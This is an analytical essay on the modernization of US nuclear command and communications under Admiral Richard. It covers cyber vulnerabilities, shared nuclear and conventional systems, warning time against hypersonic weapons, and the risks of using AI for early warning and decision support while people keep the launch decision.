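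These positions are compatible, since a network can be safe today but impossible to keep safe for another twenty years. They are also convenient for a commander who must reassure the public and deter enemies while asking Congress for money. Outsiders can't see the classified tests that might settle the matter, but the written statements give some indication of how far monitoring had progressed. In 2021 STRATCOM was still asking for sensors to monitor the whole network. A year later it described continuous monitoring as a pilot program, alongside quarterly security reports and work to correct known "shortfalls." So when Richard said he had seen no indications of compromise, the command did not yet have continuous monitoring across all of NC3. A skilled intruder might have gone unnoticed, though this doesn't mean there was one.

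Some of the protection Richard relied on came from the equipment's age. Hays notes that analog systems are less exposed to some modern cyberattacks, and that the danger grows where engineers connect them to newer digital parts. There, an attacker might introduce malware, send false signals or overload the system. Digital equipment also depends on a supply chain of chips and software that the old hardware mostly didn't have.

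The Pentagon can keep a modern digital network physically separate from the internet, but malicious code can still get in through software updates. In the SolarWinds attack, the code arrived in an update from a trusted supplier, and an update like that can infect an isolated network if technicians install it there. Shared software can also weaken redundancy. Three backup links that run the same software may all fail because of the same flaw, whereas three old systems from different decades probably won't. A standard ground network is easier to monitor and repair, but it gives up some of that accidental variety.

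The old equipment still needs replacing because it is wearing out, whether or not hackers can reach it. In his 2021 statement, Richard also promised to design protection into new systems from the start, which is better than adding it afterwards. But his confidence was based on how the existing network was built and run, so it doesn't automatically extend to a replacement with different connections. The design choices that would justify confidence in the replacement are mostly secret.

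### Sharing systems with conventional forces

David Ensor, who moderated the 2021 interview, suggested that if nuclear and conventional forces share satellites and other systems, an opponent might not know which kind of activity it was seeing and might feel forced to react.

The United States could also misread a Chinese attack. Suppose China attacks an American satellite during a war over Taiwan because the satellite helps direct ships and aircraft. If the same satellite also carries nuclear orders, officials in Washington might think China is trying to prevent retaliation before launching a nuclear strike. China would have intended only a conventional attack, but the United States would have lost part of its nuclear communications while trying to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming.

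Richard answered that no country had ever completely separated nuclear and conventional command systems. He said the first emergency action message was a telegram from President Truman, sent over the regular command system. Separate networks would cost more and make it much harder to coordinate nuclear and conventional operations. He preferred to pay for special equipment only where nuclear orders required a higher standard, and to use ordinary systems where they worked well.

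The history shows that sharing is not a new idea, but it does little to address the worry about misreading. In 1945 no other country had nuclear weapons, so no nuclear-armed opponent could have misunderstood the telegram or attacked the line that carried it.

Richard also said there was "no move to do anything differently" from the past. This is hard to accept, because he said in his February 2020 statement that future NC3 would keep some elements of its own but also draw on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the services. That might be a good way to give an order more routes, but NC3 would then use more equipment that an enemy has an ordinary military reason to attack.

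Richard said that attacking an opponent's communications is as old as shooting "the guy with the antenna," and that the United States had to protect its own without giving an opponent a reason to do something dangerous. He promised to be thoughtful about this dilemma but offered no rule for deciding which systems to separate.

Enemies target satellites, radars and communications in conventional wars. At a March 2026 hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said Iran had been targeting American ones during that year's war (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026). Because Iran has no nuclear weapons, there was little risk of mistaking those attacks for the start of a nuclear one, but similar attacks by Russia or China would carry that risk.

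### Where the program stands in 2026

Official accounts are positive. At the same March hearing, Admiral Correll said NC3 modernization was on "a good trajectory" and that STRATCOM had built an analytic model to show the Pentagon which investments would best counter new threats. The model sounds similar to the one Richard had asked for six years earlier. Correll put cyberattacks first among the new threats. Five months before the hearing, he had written that confidence in the network remained high and that its cyber defenses had improved greatly over two years, partly because Congress had set aside money for them.

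The trajectory doesn't show, however, how many of the 204 systems the services have replaced or when they expect to finish. At Correll's nomination hearing, a senator called NC3 the "fourth leg of the triad" and said General Cotton had drawn up a roadmap for it (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). Testifying for the Pentagon in April 2026, Kadlec (2026) still listed both maintaining old NC3 and modernizing it as priorities. Salem (2026) reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll said in August that the department was modernizing the network while replacing all three legs of the triad.

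The clearest progress is on individual programs. Correll pointed to the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, which will replace the E-4B flying command post, and Evolved Strategic SATCOM, a new satellite communications system. The Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract for the E-4B's replacement in 2024. The Navy's E-6B is being upgraded to fly for longer into the future. In 2021 Richard supported the Navy's preference for the C-130J, a propeller aircraft, to take over the E-6B's job of communicating with submarines. The E-6B also serves as a flying command post, and Richard was content to split the two jobs again, as the military had done during the Cold War. He said the next command post didn't have to be an aircraft if it could survive an attack.

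Hays is more cautious about how these systems will fit together. New satellites need ground stations and software that are ready at the same time, and these ground systems are growing more complex as they take in data from more networks. He also worries that nuclear requirements could get lower priority as the Pentagon tries to connect all its systems. General Stephen Whiting, who led Space Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that space-based command and control still relied partly on systems built before today's threats emerged, although new constellations of many small satellites had made it more resilient.

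The Enterprise Center has reorganized its staff under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's efficiency drive. Correll said the Pentagon would review the results within two years. The center therefore has to coordinate its busiest period of modernization under a structure that is still being evaluated.

Delays elsewhere in the nuclear program also affect NC3. Richard expected Sentinel to replace what he described as a 60-year-old circuit-switched command system with one the Air Force could defend against modern cyberattacks. If Sentinel slips further, Minuteman III may have to stay in service until as late as 2050. Unless the Air Force replaces the old command system separately, some launch crews could still depend on it decades after Richard told Congress it was time to replace it.

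## Decision time, AI and the human decision

### Warning and posture

Better communications can't give a president more warning time than the sensors provide. In the January 2021 interview published by U.S. Strategic Command, a reporter asked Richard about a study of early warning against hypersonic weapons. Richard replied that a number of things in nuclear command rest on the assumption that "we're going to have a certain amount of warning." He said the Pentagon would have to make sure this stayed true or change its posture, meaning where it keeps its forces and how ready they are.

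Richard returned to the idea soon after his Huntsville speech in *Transcript*, an interview with Heinrichs for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. "Warning and posture are related," he said, and having more of one allows changes in the other. The United States once had no missile warning and made up for it in the way it deployed its bomber bases. Richard wanted people to remember that, though he wasn't proposing to go back to it.

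A change of posture could involve putting bombers back on alert. At a May 2021 webinar, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization* (2021), Richard said "we don't have a triad day to day." Only the land-based missiles and submarines are ready for nuclear use on a normal day. Bringing the bombers back takes time and a presidential order. Sirota (2021) reports in *STRATCOM commander warns lawmakers about risks of abandoning new ICBMs* that Richard told Congress bombers would have to go on alert if the military gave up its ICBMs. Losing warning time would also add pressure to put them on alert, because a parked bomber needs notice to escape.

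### A longer flight with less warning

On 27 July 2021 China tested a weapon that makes this problem harder, a ballistic missile that carried a hypersonic glide vehicle into a partial orbit. In his March 2022 statement to the Senate, Richard said it had flown 40,000 kilometers in over 100 minutes, farther and longer than any other land-attack weapon.

The Chinese weapon takes about three times as long to arrive as a Russian ICBM, which takes about 30 minutes, but this does not necessarily give a president three times as long to decide. Flight time is useful only once people know that a weapon is coming and roughly where it will land. Infrared satellites can detect either launch. After its engines burn out, an ordinary ballistic missile coasts along a path that computers can predict. A weapon in partial orbit can approach from the south, away from the radars that watch the northern routes,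 and a glider can turn on the way down.

Gliders also fly low. A ground radar can see an object at height *h* out to a distance of about

*d* = √(2*Rh*)

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. A ballistic missile 1,000 kilometers up comes into view about 3,600 kilometers away. A glider at 50 kilometers, an altitude chosen here for illustration, comes into view at about 800. The July test averaged a little under 400 kilometers a minute, and at that speed the glider would cover those 800 kilometers in about two minutes. It would take longer if it had slowed down, and a radar placed well forward of the target would see it sooner.

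Richard wrote in his statement that the July test had "serious implications for strategic stability," but he didn't make this calculation or claim that the weapon would cut warning time. In a separate passage on missile defense, he said that lower-flying, faster and more maneuverable weapons were making it harder to detect, track and warn of an attack. He thanked Congress for funding new satellites to track these weapons. Those satellites matter more than any improvement in analysis, because software can't interpret a weapon's track unless a sensor has recorded it.

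### Where the minutes go

Faster analysis can help more against an ordinary missile, but only at certain points. The table below uses the estimates from Knight-Boyle and others given earlier, for a single ICBM fired from Russia at a US missile field.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What faster software could change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Satellites detect the engine's heat almost at once | Tell a launch from other heat sources sooner |
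| 0–10 | Officers assess the data and start calling advisers | Shorten the assessment |
| About 10 | Radars pick up the missile | Very little, since it has to rise into view |
| 10–27 | Advisers brief the president, who decides and proves their identity | Shorten the briefing |
| 27 | Last moment for an order to launch from the silos | Very little |
| 30 | The warhead lands | Nothing |

The deadline falls at minute 27 because sending the order takes about a minute and launching the missiles takes about two more. Radar confirmation comes 17 minutes before that deadline, but some analysts estimate that the president has fewer than ten minutes to decide. If the president has nine, meetings, briefings and procedure take up the other eight. Software that saved two of those eight would give the president eleven. A missile from a submarine near the coast might land in 15 minutes, which would move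 the deadline to minute 12, so the same two minutes would matter more.

A false alarm can take up just as much of the president's time. Suppose that during a real attack the software also shows a second group of missiles that doesn't exist, and officers spend three minutes ruling it out. The president then has six minutes to decide instead of nine. If there is no attack at all, the satellites' mistake may go uncorrected until about minute 10, when the radars should have detected missiles but haven't. A president who orders a launch before then does so without that check.

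The danger also depends on how rare real attacks are. Let *a* be the probability of an attack in a given hour, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none. The probability that an alarm is real is

*ad* / [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000 when there is no attack. These numbers are invented. An alarm from this system would be real only about 9 percent of the time. If a second system with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the probability of a real attack would rise to about 99 percent. But if both systems ran through the same AI program, and the second repeated the first's mistakes one time in ten, that probability would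 be only about 50 percent.

An AI model that combines satellite and radar data could weaken the main protection against a false alarm, even if it made each sensor slightly more accurate. The United States had a false alarm in November 1979, when exercise data showing a large Soviet attack appeared on live displays at NORAD and other command centers. Officers checked with the sensor sites, which had detected no missiles. The check worked because it bypassed the computers between the sensors and the officers, where the fault had occurred.

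There is still a good reason to put more software there. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2022), General James Dickinson, then head of Space Command, said that linking missile-defense radars and ships to the older warning sensors created a "massive data burden." People can't read all that data themselves in ten minutes. It would be safer to let software combine the data while keeping a direct line to each sensor.

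### Alert levels and launch authority

Richard spoke more plainly about alert levels and the president's authority than about software. He didn't mention AI in his 2019 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he defended the ICBMs' alert level and opposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He said such a promise could invite attack or coercion.

At the Brookings Institution, moderator Michael O'Hanlon asked Richard about critics who say the missiles are on "hair-trigger alert." Richard replied "that's not a thing" and compared the missiles to a parked car. He said a car starts within a second or two and has only two locks, a key fob and a button, but cars don't start themselves and drive around. Nuclear weapons, he said, have "scores of technical, procedural, and personnel interlocks." He added that all US weapons were under positive control and would do "exactly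 what the president says to do or not do."

That is a reasonable answer to people who fear that a missile might launch itself. But many critics of high alert fear instead that a president will give a valid order because of a false warning of incoming missiles. In that case, the interlocks would work as designed and offer no protection.

Richard said a surprise attack in peacetime, a "bolt out of the blue," was unlikely because the United States had built submarines that could survive it and had developed the ability to launch under attack. He worried more about limited nuclear use growing out of a conventional war. A president might then have days to think, but the danger of misreading a particular launch would be higher than in peacetime.

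Richard gave his fullest recorded answer on launch authority when a reporter asked whether he would carry out an order from President Trump for a nuclear strike on Iran's nuclear program. He said he would follow any legal order and refuse any illegal one. He called who should have the authority "a political question," and said that the existing system had worked well for 70 years and that he didn't recommend changing it. The Defense Writers Group's *Admiral Charles R. Richard* (2021) dates this exchange to 5 January, the day before the attack on the Capitol. STRATCOM's transcript is dated 8 January, which can make his answer look like a response to the attack.

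### What Richard's command said about AI

Under Richard, STRATCOM planned to use AI mainly to handle information and modernize systems. In his April 2021 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he counted AI among the "enablers" of new NC3 but gave no example of what AI would do there.

In March 2022, Richard told senators that STRATCOM had set up a Command Data and AI Center, following guidance from the deputy secretary of defense and recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress. The center was to apply advanced AI to the command's "most intractable problems," which he didn't name. The command was hiring specialists and building computing capacity, some of it in the cloud.

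STRATCOM had also finished a 90-day pilot to see whether commercial companies and unusual sources of unclassified data could help with some of its hardest problems. Richard reported no results, so the pilot shows only that STRATCOM was interested in such tools.

Richard promised to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the department adopted in 2020. They make staff responsible for the AI they use and call for people to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The principles cover AI throughout the department but don't reserve nuclear decisions for people. Neither passage on AI deals with who decides whether to launch.

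Other people and documents were more explicit than Richard about keeping a human in the decision. The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review*, published while he still led STRATCOM, promised to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Richard served under that policy but didn't write those words. His successor, General Cotton, later called for a "human decision in the loop." Attributing that phrase to Richard gives him a clearer position on AI than his own statements support.

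In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement, which didn't include Russia, is narrower than the American review because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also cites a 2024 US national security memorandum as a ban on AI-controlled launches. A later president can withdraw such a memorandum without asking Congress.

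### The article with Anshu Roy

Richard argued for AI much more forcefully after he retired. He and Anshu Roy wrote an article that called the technology "ready now" for military work, according to Grant's *Navy Admiral Pushes Pentagon To Use AI Tools Now*, a summary for the Lexington Institute, a defense think tank. The summary is undated, but Grant describes Richard as retired, so it was written after January 2023.

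Richard and Roy wanted the military to use AI for everything from Pentagon budgets to unfolding crises. They wrote that planners were already using it to collect early signs of danger and warn leaders "much earlier than in the past." They also thought that new kinds of data could reveal "unmaskable signatures," or traces of activity that an opponent can't hide. They expected such clues to help when China and other countries apply pressure that stops short of war, as those countries often do.

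Roy had a commercial interest in this argument. According to Just Security's *Anshu Roy*, he is the founder and chief executive of Rhombus Power and the architect of Guardian, an AI platform that several government agencies use. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *A Conversation with Dr. Anshu Roy* is an interview with him about early warning and his work with the Pentagon. The project is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology.

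It is less clear whether Richard also had a financial interest. His official IDA biography lists no position at Rhombus. That doesn't rule one out, because the short biography omits his appointment, reported by ExecutiveBiz, as an adviser to the nuclear fusion company Fuse. Writing an article with an AI executive isn't evidence of payment, but readers should know what Roy's company sells.

The strategic warning they described relies on signs of a possible attack, such as troop movements or unusual purchases, that appear days or months ahead. Missile sensors detect an attack only once it has begun. An extra week would be worth far more than two minutes saved in a conference call, because a president could talk to the other government, move forces out of danger or ask for new options while planners still had time to design them. Early warning would also suit the danger Richard worried about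 most, a conventional war that turns nuclear.

SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) makes a similar case, citing AI's growing ability to process large amounts of data, as well as reports that commercial systems predicted events leading up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those reports are encouraging, but one correct prediction is weak evidence of how often the same systems predicted wars that never happened. American intelligence agencies also warned of the invasion, so the value of the AI predictions depends on how much they added to what analysts already knew.

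A mistaken forecast could make a crisis worse. If AI wrongly predicted a Russian attack, the president might put bombers on alert. Russian officers would see the bombers moving and could think the United States was preparing to strike. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology in nuclear crises, lists the ability to anticipate an opponent's actions as a risk factor for escalation. Its definition of escalation risk includes both miscalculation and pressure to take military action that might prove uncontrollable.

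### Can AI advise while people decide?

Richard and Roy accepted that AI would sometimes be wrong. According to Grant's summary, their answer was openness about what goes into a system, humility and a rigorous process for reaching a judgment. Those rules suit a budget or a forecast that analysts can debate for a week, but during a missile attack, checking the system's inputs would use up the minutes the AI was supposed to save.

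Under that pressure, people may accept the machine's output without questioning it, which researchers call automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will enter nuclear operations first through early-warning sensors and decision support, and lists automation bias and invented information among the hazards. Leaders who overrate AI will be more exposed to both. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, warns that misjudging what AI can do may lead to over-reliance.

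Nobody knows how large this effect is on a president, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a leader who believes that warheads are twenty minutes away. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. Training that includes deliberate system errors would help staff learn when to doubt the system, though a president may spend very little time in such exercises.

AI could also affect the decision through how it presents the options. Suppose STRATCOM used it to rank strike options by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. Large, early strikes would probably rank near the top, and waiting would score zero. The president would still choose freely from the list, so a person would be in the loop, but the ranking would already have favored an attack. Ranking the options by civilians spared, or by the chance of ending the war, could produce a very different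 order.

People already filter the options when they prepare the black book, but they work under orders. Richard told his Brookings audience that a STRATCOM commander can't set his own objectives. If software filtered the options, someone with authority would likewise have to approve what it optimizes, and the briefing would have to include waiting as an option even when the model ranked it last.

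A rule that only people may order a launch wouldn't cover most of AI's influence on the decision. GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander* reports that STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so some of that influence could begin well outside the command. If analysts at the agency used AI to decide which reports to send, the AI's selections would shape the briefing before any nuclear officer saw it. The *Nuclear Posture Review*'s wording about "informing" a decision could cover such cases, but only if officials worked out which steps counted as critical.

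The best reply to these worries is that presidents already decide with poor information and very little time. A system that detects a faulty sensor, or identifies an apparent attack as a satellite launch, could prevent a disaster. Without AI, people would still make the hurried judgments that critics of launch on warning have complained about for decades. This argument is stronger for tools that help people reject a false warning than for tools that recommend a quick launch, because a mistake by the first kind would usually leave time for another check.

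Because submarines could still retaliate after an attack, a president who distrusts a warning can wait for proof. Secure retaliatory forces therefore protect better against bad AI advice than a few extra minutes of analysis would, and Richard's own case for submarines supports this.

AI could weaken that protection if it helped countries find submarines or mobile missiles. The Federation of American Scientists lists the loss of an assured second strike among the hazards of AI, and China may feel that danger sooner than the United States. In his 2022 statement, Richard reported that China had built large warning radars, put at least one launch-detection satellite into orbit and begun rotating missile brigades through "high alert duty." He took these as signs that China wanted to be able to launch on warning. If better American surveillance convinced Chinese leaders that their missiles couldn't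 survive, they would have more reason to launch quickly. An American president's safety would then depend partly on how well China's warning system handled a false alarm.
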